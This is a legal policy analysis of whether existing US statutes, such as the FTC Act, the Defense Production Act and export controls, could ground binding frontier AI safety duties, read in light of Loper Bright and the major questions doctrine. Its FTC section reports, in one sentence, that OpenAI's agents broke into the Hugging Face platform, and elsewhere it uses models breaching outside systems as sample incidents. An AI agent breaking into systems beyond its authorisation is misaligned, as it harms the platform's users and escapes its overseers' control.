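# Existing federal statutes as a basis for frontier AI safety rules in the United States

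## What an agency needs before it can bind an AI developer

A US federal agency can make a private company do something only if Congress has passed a law giving the agency that power. Giving an agency this power is called delegation, and the power itself is called statutory authority. For medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, Congress sets the purpose and the limits, and an agency writes the detailed requirements. Congress has made no such delegation for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, or for the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

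As of December 4, 2026, Congress had enacted no statute on the safety of frontier models. That day, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described a set of bills and drafts with no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. The law that President Trump signed on December 3 concerns permits and the electricity that AI data centers use, and does not regulate the models themselves (AP, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*).

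Anyone who wants a binding federal safety rule in the meantime has to base it on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. Possible sources include the laws on consumer protection, product safety, communications, cyber incident reporting, defense production, exports, national emergencies, government contracts and weapons. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that "No federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong," in remarks reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Several agencies do have some authority that affects frontier developers, but its extent is disputed.

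### Four duties to try on each statute

The question of whether a statute "covers AI" is too vague, because a statute might let an agency demand a report from a developer but not stop a release. Four sample duties make the question specific enough to test.

| Duty | Concrete version |
|---|---|
| Report | The developer notifies a federal agency within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident, such as a model breaking into an outside computer system or a thief copying the model. |
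| Test | The developer gives a federal evaluator access to each new frontier model 30 days before release and hands over its own results on dangerous capabilities. |
| Secure | The developer protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to a standard that the agency sets, and pays for a yearly outside audit. |
| Withhold | On a written order that names the model, the developer keeps it off the market, or withdraws it from customers within 24 hours. |

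AP reported that bills in Congress contain duties similar to reporting, testing and withdrawal, with withdrawal taking the form of a "kill switch". These three duties and the fourth, withholding, place very different burdens on the developer. Reporting requires some paperwork and giving up some secrecy, while withholding can mean losing the whole product, so a developer has far more reason to fight it in court.

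### Rules, orders, information demands and guidance

An agency with statutory authority still has to act in some legal form. The general law on this is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. According to ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, it sets procedures for two kinds of agency decision, rulemaking and adjudication, and restates how courts review the results. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, a rule is an agency statement of future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is the agency's final disposition of any other matter, including the grant or refusal of a license.

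For a developer, rules and orders differ in practice mostly in reach and speed. A rule usually applies to every company of a certain kind from some future date, while an order applies to the company it names. An agency ordinarily makes a binding rule through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with its reasons.

Some agencies can move faster. The Institute for Law & AI's July 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, gives two examples from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. On August 26, 2022, the bureau sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter requiring it, effective immediately, to get a license for certain exports to China and Russia. In October 2023 the bureau issued an interim rule banning exports of two redesigned Nvidia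 chips to China, and waived the usual 30-day wait so that the ban took effect within days.

Information demands are a lighter tool. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require companies to provide confidential business information for an industry study without alleging wrongdoing. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supply for national defense, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Powers like these could partly support the reporting duty, but they would not let an agency keep a model off the market, even if the information it received was alarming.

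Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law requires or how the agency plans to enforce it, and it does not bind companies. A developer that ignores FTC guidance on deceptive chatbots breaks the law only if its conduct violates the FTC Act itself, as courts interpret it. Guidance can still change companies' behavior, because they can learn from it what conduct might lead to a lawsuit.

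An agency's power to license AI developers has to come from a statute other than the Administrative Procedure Act, which only regulates how agencies use licensing power they already have. The Act counts any "permit, certificate, approval, registration" or other form of permission as a license. That definition would easily cover a requirement that developers get approval before release, but it doesn't authorize an agency to impose one.

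Courts then check the result. Under section 706 of the Act, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Scope of review*, a court must set aside agency action that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's statutory authority, or made without the required procedure. If an agency issued the 72-hour reporting rule, a developer could argue that the agency never explained why it chose 72 hours, that it skipped the comment period, that compulsory reports violate the First Amendment, or that no statute lets this agency demand them. An agency that loses on the explanation or the comment period can correct the error and reissue the rule, but if it loses on statutory authority, only Congress can grant the power it lacks.

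### What an executive order adds

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can direct an agency to use a power and specify how, but it cannot create power over companies beyond what a statute or the Constitution already gives. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills for this reason.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report on their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of adversarial safety tests. Commerce was imposing the requirement by January 29, 2024. The order did not say which provision of the Defense Production Act it relied on, but the Institute for Law & AI inferred from its wording and later official statements that the main one was probably section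 705. The legal force of the duty depended entirely on that section. Critics of the order therefore focused on the statute, arguing that a law about production could not support restrictions.

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, by contrast, asks developers to submit models for testing voluntarily and disclaims any mandatory licensing (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The order probably could not have required more. A month earlier, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had argued that the administration lacked authority to make vetting of frontier models compulsory, and had proposed a voluntary scheme instead.

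Whether the scheme stayed voluntary in practice is in dispute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in 2026 that Trump had taken control of frontier releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without explicit statutory authority. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not made its framework public, which makes the charge hard to check from outside. Even if the charge is right, companies do not give the government legal authority by going along with a request, including one they are afraid to refuse. If the government punished a developer for refusing, the developer could go to court and ask which statute the government was enforcing.

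### Who decides what the statute means

Until June 2024, courts reviewing an agency's reading of a statute followed the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges themselves would have rejected. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

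The case concerned a fisheries statute that let the government require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data. The statute named three groups that had to cover the cost, and Atlantic herring boats were not among them. In 2020, the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a rule that made herring boats hire their own observers whenever the agency required one and did not supply one at government expense. The agency estimated that this would cost up to $710 a day and could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. A federal appeals court in Washington found the statute "not wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the agency, and a second appeals court also upheld the rule. The Supreme Court took the cases only to decide whether to keep *Chevron*, which it overruled.

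A frontier developer could easily end up in the same position as the herring boats in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), which were told to pay for onboard observers under a statute that did not say who pays. This could happen if a statute let an agency require safety testing without saying who pays, and the agency ordered developers to hire government-approved evaluators. Before 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute that was silent on a question. In Loper Bright, the Supreme Court said of such readings that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible," so a court must now find the best reading for itself.

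Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if the agency reasoned carefully, adopted the reading soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. This is little help with AI, because an agency that concludes in 2026 that a statute from 1934 or 1950 covers language models has no settled practice to point to. The Court also said that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment. Old laws can still apply to new technology, and the FTC has already used its ban on deceptive practices against companies running deceptive chatbots. But the statute's existing words must cover the model, even if a broader reading would be useful.

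The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review an agency's findings of fact deferentially, so they would still give a lot of weight to a finding that a model can write working malware. Whether the model is a "product" is a question of law, and courts would give the agency's answer only as much weight as its reasoning justified.

*Loper Bright* also preserved agency discretion where Congress granted it. A statute may expressly let an agency define a term, direct it to fill in the details of a scheme, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". In those cases, the best reading of the statute is that the agency has discretion, and courts "must respect the delegation" (opinion quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024). Courts still determine the limits of the delegated power and check that the agency's decision is reasoned and falls within them.

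Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain the information he deems necessary or appropriate, but only to enforce or administer the Act. A court would probably give him wide latitude over which documents to demand, but it would decide for itself whether collecting AI safety test results is part of administering a law on defense production. Most of the candidate statutes similarly combine broad discretion with a limited scope, and the limits on scope are usually the problem for AI rules. For powers of vast economic or political significance, the Supreme Court also requires clear authorization from Congress under the major questions doctrine.

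### The two surveys of 2024

The federal government has never published a full inventory of its powers over AI. In a 2019 executive order and 2020 guidance from the White House budget office, the first Trump administration directed agencies to identify theirs. Only the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have answered in detail, according to the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. Two outside surveys in mid-2024 were partial attempts at an inventory.

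The memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI examined whether existing law could support a comprehensive regime under which the government would track and license both AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and license the models' dissemination. Its short answer was "no". It also ranked eleven groups of authorities by likely usefulness and estimated whether the government would use each one.

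| Rank | Authority | Likelihood of use, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act | Already in use to track model creation; further use reasonably likely |
| 2 | Export controls | Already in use for chips; new uses likely soon |
| 3 | Emergency powers | Foreign-transactions law already in use; Communications Act power unlikely |
| 4 | Conditions on federal funding | Reasonably likely |
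| 5 | FTC consumer protection | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for tracking |
| 6 | Review of foreign investment | Unlikely as a direct tool, possibly a useful support |
| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely |
| 8 | Copyright law | Unlikely as a direct tool |
| 9 | Antitrust law | Unlikely as a direct tool |
| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Unlikely |
| 11 | Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens | Unlikely |

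The memorandum's list is deliberately overinclusive, so inclusion is not an endorsement. The ranking also reflects usefulness for a licensing regime in particular. A statute near the bottom might still support one narrow duty, and one near the top might support little more than reporting.

The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact looked instead for ways to put safeguards on the use of AI across the economy. Their June 2024 survey covered the White House, the Labor and Education departments, and the housing and financial regulators, and made more than 80 recommendations. They left out the FTC and the Commerce Department, which have perhaps the most obvious claims to authority over frontier developers, but credited both with having made a start on their own.

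Most of the survey's proposals therefore concern the companies that deploy AI. *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, 2024), which summarizes the survey, suggested that the budget office could require federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of American workers, to test automated employment systems before using them. The boldest proposal was to designate the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as systemically important to the financial system, which would put them under Federal Reserve supervision. That would reach companies close to frontier development, but its purpose would be financial stability, so it seems unlikely to produce a duty to test a model for cyberattack skills. Klarman and Conner had "little doubt" that the executive actions they listed would fall short.

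Parts of both surveys are out of date. The second Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era AI orders and guidance, as the CHRO Association noted, and this ended the reporting program that the "already in use" entry at the top of the table refers to. The authorization of the Defense Production Act that the memorandum described ran only to September 2025. The other survey relied on the same executive order and on a 2024 budget office memo about the government's own use of AI. It was also published weeks before the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, though it warned that the Court seemed likely to limit or overturn that decision. The estimates of likely use were forecasts about an administration that has since left office, so they deserve little weight now. The analysis of what each statute's words cover is much less out of date, because rescinding an executive order does not change the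 statute it was based on.

Neither survey predicts how its proposals would fare in court. The Institute for Law & AI thought the outcome would depend too heavily on how an agency carried out the proposals. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact called an analysis of litigation risk "a necessary precursor to action" but left it to others.

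## When courts demand clear authorization from Congress

*Loper Bright* requires courts to find the best reading of a statute. For the largest powers, the major questions doctrine also requires clear authorization from Congress, so an agency can lose even if its reading fits the statute's words naturally.

The doctrine works as an argument:

1. The agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance.
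2. The agency has never claimed this power before, or finds it in a minor provision.
3. The statute's text does not clearly grant the power.
4. So the agency does not have the power, and its rule fails.

The conclusion depends on the first and third premises. The second is mostly evidence, because if nobody noticed a huge power in a statute for fifty years, Congress probably didn't mean to put it there.

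In his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs, Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that the doctrine changes the result only when the agency would otherwise have won. If an ordinary reading of the statute does not give the agency the power it claims, the agency loses without the doctrine.

The major questions doctrine has no precise definition and has changed over time, according to *The Major Questions Doctrine*, a critical article in the California Law Review. The doctrine began as a limit on judges' deference to agencies, and lawyers now more often describe it as a presumption against agency authority. The Supreme Court has never set a dollar threshold, so an agency often can't know in advance whether its rule will count as major.

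### Six claims of power that failed

| Case | Words the government relied on | Power it claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "Drugs", including articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" | Regulate tobacco products | The tobacco industry |
| *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) | "Air pollutant" | Require permits for greenhouse gas emissions | Millions of small sources, including shops, schools and churches |
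| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halt evictions during the pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Impose a Covid vaccine mandate | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | Move electricity generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
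| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student aid provisions | Cancel student loans | $430 billion |

The Court has used different measures of significance. It considered the cost of the program in the student loan case and the number of people affected in the vaccine case. In *Utility Air*, it considered how far the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would extend its authority into everyday life, since a law that people associated with factories would have covered apartment buildings. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in that case that the Court expects Congress "to speak clearly" when it gives an agency decisions of this significance.

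For the second premise, the Court looks at the agency's past actions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had repeatedly said it had no jurisdiction over tobacco. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had not adopted a broad public health rule like the vaccine mandate in its half century of existence. The Court also considers whether the subject suits the agency. The eviction ban came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which specializes in disease and has no particular expertise in housing. In *West Virginia*, the Court thought it unlikely that Congress had put the power to reshape the energy industry in a "previously little-used backwater" of the Clean Air Act.

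The doctrine departs most from ordinary reading in its third premise. Nicotine does affect the functions of the body, and closing coal plants does reduce emissions. Justice Neil Gorsuch acknowledged in *Learning Resources* that the agencies in several of these cases had a strong argument from the plain words of the statutes. They lost because those words were too general to authorize such a large power.

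The Court does not insist on particular words. Gorsuch wrote that the phrase "tax on imported goods" would have authorized tariffs just as the word "tariff" would. By the same logic, a statute authorizing an agency to approve "software capable of attacking computer systems" before its sale would probably cover a frontier model without mentioning AI. A general power to protect the public would probably not be enough.

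### Major rules that survived

On the day it blocked OSHA's vaccine mandate, the Court allowed a federal vaccine requirement for millions of workers at health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money (*Biden v. Missouri*, 2022). The statute let the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set safety requirements for those facilities and did not mention vaccines. The Court stressed that states commonly required vaccinations for health workers and that the federal government regularly made these workers take other precautions. The dissenters objected that the federal government had not traditionally required vaccines for them, but the requirement was close enough to what the department already did for the Court to allow it.

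*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is more encouraging for an agency that wants to apply an old law to a new problem. The EPA had argued that it lacked authority over greenhouse gases from new vehicles, partly because the subject was too important for Congress to have left to it by implication. The Court disagreed, relying on the plain language of the Clean Air Act. In *Utility Air* (2014), however, the Court read "air pollutant" in the Act's permitting provisions to exclude the same gases. The cases differed largely in their consequences. The 2007 decision added a pollutant to the vehicle emission standards the EPA already set, while the EPA's reading in *Utility Air* would have extended a permit system to millions of buildings that had never needed one.

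### The tariff case

In 2025, President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. He taxed imports from all trading partners at 10 percent or more, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) puts the revenue at more than $200 billion. The government told the Court that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion.

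On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorize the President to impose tariffs. Only parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's main opinion had a majority. In those parts, he and five other justices explained that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress and that the power to "regulate" imports does not include taxing them. They noted that the Act never mentions tariffs or duties, that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, and that no earlier President had used the Act to impose tariffs.

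Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the part that applied the major questions doctrine, so it reflects the view of three justices and is not a holding of the Court.

| Justices | The tariffs | The major questions doctrine | An exception for foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unlawful | Applies, and the Act is not clear enough | None for tariffs; other powers left open |
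| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same result | No view stated |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | Valid, but the Act is clear enough | Yes |

The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts replied that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in the student loan case. He quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

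Roberts was more cautious about foreign affairs. He accepted that Congress may well intend to give the President wide flexibility in many foreign affairs and national security matters. But the President has no peacetime power of his own to impose tariffs, and Roberts did not expect Congress to give up its tariff power in vague language. He expressly set aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

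Kavanaugh would have gone much further. He wrote that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and that Congress often writes such statutes broadly because events abroad are hard to predict. He thought judges should read them as written, without a presumption against the President, even if the President's action has large effects at home. He drew on his 2025 opinion in another case, in which he described the exception as covering "national security or foreign policy contexts".

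Gorsuch accepted a narrower exception. He thought the doctrine does not apply when the President uses only powers that the Constitution gives him directly, and may apply with less force where those powers overlap with Congress's, as they do over the armed forces. He thought Kavanaugh's test was far too broad, because climate change and Covid were global problems too and the Court had still applied the doctrine to rules about both.

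Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch sees it as protecting Congress's lawmaking power by requiring a clear grant of any extraordinary power. Barrett treats it as part of reading a law in context, since a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. She wrote that "less obvious" clues can sometimes be enough. An agency whose statute supports its claim to power without explicitly granting that power would probably have a better chance with Barrett than with Gorsuch.

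Justice Elena Kagan, who had dissented in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, said she had not changed her mind about the doctrine. She counted 99 combinations of the Act's verbs and objects, such as "block" and "transfer", and found that none except the disputed one raised revenue. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also relied on committee reports, which described a power to control or freeze foreign property. An agency could therefore lose the votes of all three justices who are skeptical of the doctrine even if they don't apply it.

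The Regulatory Review concluded that the ruling left the doctrine "more tenuous". That seems right for foreign affairs, where only three justices applied it and they left room for exceptions, but wrong for a domestic AI rule. The three dissenters accept the doctrine in domestic cases, and one of them, Kavanaugh, called himself a strong proponent of it. Along with Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, they make six justices who would probably apply it to an agency that claimed sweeping power over American AI developers.

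### Two AI rules under one old statute

Suppose a 1970s statute lets an agency issue rules "necessary to protect the public" from hazardous goods, and separately lets it require manufacturers to report accidents. The agency has collected these reports for decades but has never required approval before a sale. In 2027 it issues two rules for frontier developers. One requires them to file a report within 72 hours of a serious incident, and the other forbids them from releasing a frontier model without a license.

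Suppose also that a court has already accepted that the statute covers a model. If the statute doesn't, the court would strike down both rules on an ordinary reading and never reach the major questions doctrine.

| Test | Incident report | License before release |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Small: staff time and some loss of secrecy | Vast: the agency could keep a developer's main product off the market |
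| Past practice | Decades of similar reports | None |
| Fit with expertise | Fairly good for accidents, weaker for cyberattacks | Poor, unless the agency can judge a model's capabilities |
| Text | An express power to require reports | General words about protecting the public |
| Likely result | Probably survives | Probably fails |

The table's last three tests draw on Kavanaugh's list of factors in *Learning Resources*, which he took from the earlier cases. Gorsuch largely agreed with the list but warned that it isn't exhaustive and that an agency can satisfy one factor and still lose. The license does badly on all of these tests, so the agency would need much stronger statutory text to defend it.

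Even an express power to issue licenses might not authorize an agency to impose what is in effect a ban. Gorsuch described an 1857 case about Cahaba, Alabama, whose charter let the town license liquor sellers. The town set the price of a license at $1,000, and the state court decided that this amounted to a ban on liquor, which the charter did not expressly authorize. A developer could make the same argument if an agency used a routine registration power to set a safety standard that no current model could meet. However, the example comes from one justice's concurrence and does not bind other courts.

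A duty to test before release is harder to classify. It is formally a demand for information, but if the developer must give a federal evaluator access 30 days before release, it also delays the product by up to 30 days. The duty would look much more like a license if the agency could extend the delay.

### "Reporting is a minor requirement"

This is a good defense of the incident report, but a developer could try to get around it by challenging the agency's authority instead of the rule itself. If the agency relied on its general authority to protect the public, the developer would point out that a reading broad enough to support any duty the agency thinks necessary would also support licensing. Judges might then treat even a small use of that authority as a claim to vast power.

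The tariff decision gives this argument some support. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act authorizes no tariffs at all, so even a one-dollar tariff would have been unlawful, as Kavanaugh complained. But the majority reached that result by interpreting the word "regulate", and in earlier major questions cases the Court gave a lot of weight to what the government actually did. A court would probably not call a reporting duty major just because someone could argue that the same clause also authorizes licensing.

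The agency can mostly avoid the problem by relying on the statute's reporting provision rather than on the agency's general powers. It would also be wise to issue the reporting requirement separately from any licensing rule.

### "National security is exempt"

No majority of the Court has adopted a national security exception. The three dissenters in *Learning Resources* support one, and the three justices who consider the doctrine unnecessary would read the statute in the ordinary way whether or not it concerned security. Six justices could therefore decline to apply the doctrine in a genuine foreign affairs case. The government would still have to win on the ordinary meaning of the statute, and it lost the tariff case on that ground.

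It is harder to say whether a rule for American developers selling to American customers belongs in this category. In his opinion, Kavanaugh emphasized statutes that expressly concern foreign affairs and relied on older cases that distinguish external affairs from internal ones. A restriction on sending model weights abroad fits that description well, but a license for releasing a chatbot in Ohio does not, even if the government fears that a foreign military will use it. Gorsuch would also ask which independent presidential power the rule draws on, and the steel seizure case of 1952 suggests that the President has little such power over private industry at home.

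The government's choice of statute therefore matters more than its reasons for acting. A rule issued under a consumer law probably won't qualify for the exception just because it serves a security purpose, since judges would ask what Congress intended when it passed that law.

### "Congress used broad words so that the law could cover new technology"

Kagan has defended this view for years. In her *West Virginia* dissent, she argued that members of Congress know they cannot anticipate changing circumstances, so they use broad language and leave the details to agencies with more expertise. This view also has support in the case law. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Court let the federal energy regulator set rules for paying electricity users to cut their demand at busy times, under a 1930s statute that did not mention the practice.

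The Court has been much less receptive when an agency relies on an old statute to claim a new kind of control. It was skeptical that a workplace safety provision adopted decades before the pandemic authorized a mandate for tens of millions of people, even though an infectious disease can clearly make a workplace unsafe.

The decisions are fairly consistent if one distinguishes applying an existing power to something new from claiming a new power. The EPA already set standards for vehicle emissions, so it could add greenhouse gases. An agency that already collects accident reports can similarly argue that it may collect them from AI developers. An agency that has never approved products before sale would be claiming a new power if it began requiring such approval for AI systems, and the novelty of the technology would not strengthen its case. This distinction is only a rough guide, since the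 Court has not announced it as a rule and lawyers can often describe the same action either way.

### "An order against one company is not a major rule"

All six failed claims concerned national programs or rules for many people or businesses. An agency that ordered one developer to withdraw one model could argue that its action was different because the order would rest on facts about that model and directly affect only one company.

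The defense is plausible for an order to fix a security flaw. It is much weaker for an order to withdraw a leading model, because a single frontier developer may have a great many customers, including businesses that have built products on the model. The agency's reading of the statute would also apply to every other developer. If the agency issued the same order to each of them, a court would probably notice that it had created a national policy without writing a rule.

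The company could also cite an English case of 1786 from Gorsuch's history, in which the Company of Cutlers seized some forks that it considered badly made. The owner won because Parliament had not expressly given the cutlers the power to confiscate goods. The judges objected to the kind of power the cutlers had used, even though the dispute had no vast economic significance. On that approach, an agency couldn't avoid the problem by choosing a single target. But courts do consider significance in modern major questions cases, so a narrow order should still be safer than a rule for the whole industry.

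### Whether failed AI bills count against an agency

In *West Virginia*, the Court ruled against the EPA partly because Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined to enact" a program like the one the agency adopted. A developer could make the same argument against an AI licensing requirement, since members of Congress have proposed AI safety duties that Congress has not enacted. An agency that imposed those duties would arguably be making a decision that Congress chose not to make.

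Failed bills are weak evidence of what an old statute means. Bills fail because of crowded calendars and disputes over details, and some members may vote no because they think agencies already have the power. The 1970s Congress that passed the hypothetical statute also had no view on bills from the 2020s. Gorsuch himself warned in *Learning Resources* against confusing legislative intent that Congress never enacted with the law, a warning that is hard to reconcile with giving failed bills much weight.

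Enacted laws are better evidence than failed bills. In the tobacco case, Congress had passed several statutes on cigarette labeling and advertising on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. Congress has passed no comparable laws on frontier models, so an agency that required a license for them would not be contradicting any. Failed bills would weaken the agency's case most if Congress had voted down a proposal for the same license, at the same agency, shortly before the rule. Years of stalled bills with different designs would weaken it less, though a court already inclined to reject the license would probably cite them anyway.

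Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* warns that the doctrine could obstruct congressional as well as administrative action on AI. Congress can easily guard against this by writing the agency's power plainly into the statute. The risk is that a compromise bill will tell an agency to "ensure AI safety" without saying whether it can require licenses, leaving the courts to decide.

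### How nondelegation differs

The major questions doctrine concerns whether Congress gave an agency a power, while the nondelegation doctrine concerns whether the Constitution allowed Congress to do so. When an agency loses on a major question, the statute stands, and Congress can grant the power in clearer words. A nondelegation violation invalidates the grant itself, so Congress has to add limits or make the decision itself. The usual nondelegation test requires only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, which Gorsuch called relatively lax. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a program that subsidizes phone and internet service, but Kagan wrote for the majority that "the guidance needed is greater" for actions that affect the entire national economy. *The New Nondelegation*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the major questions doctrine also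 limits delegation, because judges can read a broad statute narrowly without declaring it unconstitutional. If Congress clearly let an agency license every frontier model but gave it no standard for deciding who gets a license, the law would satisfy the major questions doctrine, but a developer would still have a nondelegation claim.

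## Unfair and deceptive practices: FTC enforcement against one company at a time

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. It covers AI developers and nearly all other businesses, except banks, airlines, common carriers and a few others. The FTC usually applies the ban after the fact, and most companies it accuses settle. If it believes a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint, hold a hearing and order the company to stop, and the company can challenge that order in a federal appeals court. The FTC can also ask a federal court for an injunction.

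The FTC has a separate procedure for industry-wide rules. It has brought cases against single companies for decades, so a case about one developer's false claim or careless release would probably not trigger the major questions doctrine, though an order that amounted to a licensing system might.

Since 1983, the FTC has defined a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect their conduct or decisions about a product (Federal Register, 2016). The FTC does not have to prove that the deception actually injured anyone, according to an outline of the law by the advertisers' association ANA.

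Unfairness is harder to prove. Under section 5(n), which Congress added in 1994 and which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may treat public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for that finding. It therefore can't find a release unfair just because the release conflicts with a national policy on AI safety.

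### Releasing a model without adequate testing

Suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether it can break into bank accounts, and criminals use it to empty thousands of them. The injury is clearly substantial, but the account holders may never have used the model.

The FTC can probably act even when the people harmed are not the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for a website that created checks without verifying that the user controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. The strangers were consumers, though not the website's customers, and the court found that the company had helped cause their losses.

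The case is weaker if the direct victim is a large company, because Section 5(n) protects "consumers" and does not define the word. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in some fraud cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A complaint about an attack like this one would be stronger if the FTC could show harm to the platform's individual users.

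Deaths and injuries can also support a finding of unfairness, since the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness includes unwarranted health and safety risks. But if a model helped a terrorist start an epidemic, the victims' connection to any consumer transaction would be much weaker than in *Neovi*. A court might decide that Congress did not intend a consumer law to cover that kind of harm.

The second condition is easier to meet for bystanders than for users. Someone who has never heard of the model cannot avoid what a criminal does with it, while a developer can argue that its customers ignored a clear warning.

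The third condition depends heavily on how the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is "offering the model", the developer can count everything useful the model does as a benefit, and will probably win. If it is "releasing the model without a two-week test", the only relevant benefit is the time and money the developer saved by skipping the test. The FTC would be wise to choose the narrower description.

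### Rare catastrophes and the word "likely"

Suppose nobody has been hurt yet, but experts see a 1 in 1,000 chance that the untested model will contribute to a disaster with a million victims. The expected number of victims is 1,000 (0.001 × 1,000,000), but the most probable number is zero, so it is unclear whether the release is "likely" to cause substantial injury.

In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, the FTC held that a practice could be unfair if the potential injury was large, even if its probability was low. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit temporarily blocked the FTC's order later that year, writing that it did not read the statute's word "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. That ruling was preliminary, and the court's final decision in 2018 rested on other grounds, so the question is still open.

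A developer could probably get the question before the same court, the Eleventh Circuit. Section 5(c) lets a company seek review in any circuit where it used the disputed practice or does business, and a frontier developer with customers nationwide does business in Florida and Georgia, which are in that circuit.

An older FTC decision, *International Harvester* (1984), is more helpful to the agency. It concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel when the driver opened the tank. The FTC considered the maker's failure to warn drivers unfair, even though serious accidents affected fewer than one tractor in 100,000. However, those accidents had already happened. For a catastrophe without precedent, the FTC would have to rely on test results, near misses and expert estimates, and the developer would dispute all of them. Unfairness is therefore a plausible basis for acting on thefts and break-ins,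 but a poor one for the rarest and worst risks.

### Breaking a published safety promise

A deception claim avoids most of these problems. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that the company will test every new model for dangerous cyber capabilities and will not release one above a stated threshold without certain safeguards. The developer tells business customers about the framework, then skips the test to meet a launch date. The FTC would need to show that the promise was misleading and that it mattered to customers, without having to estimate the probability of a disaster.

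The developer would still have some defenses:

- **Wording.** "We will test" is a promise, while "we aim to test where appropriate" may not be. A framework that the company can revise at any time is also harder to break, although a secret departure from the current version could still mislead people.
- **Audience.** Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, if a company directs a claim mainly at a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A developer might say that it wrote its framework for researchers and legislators, who are not buying anything.
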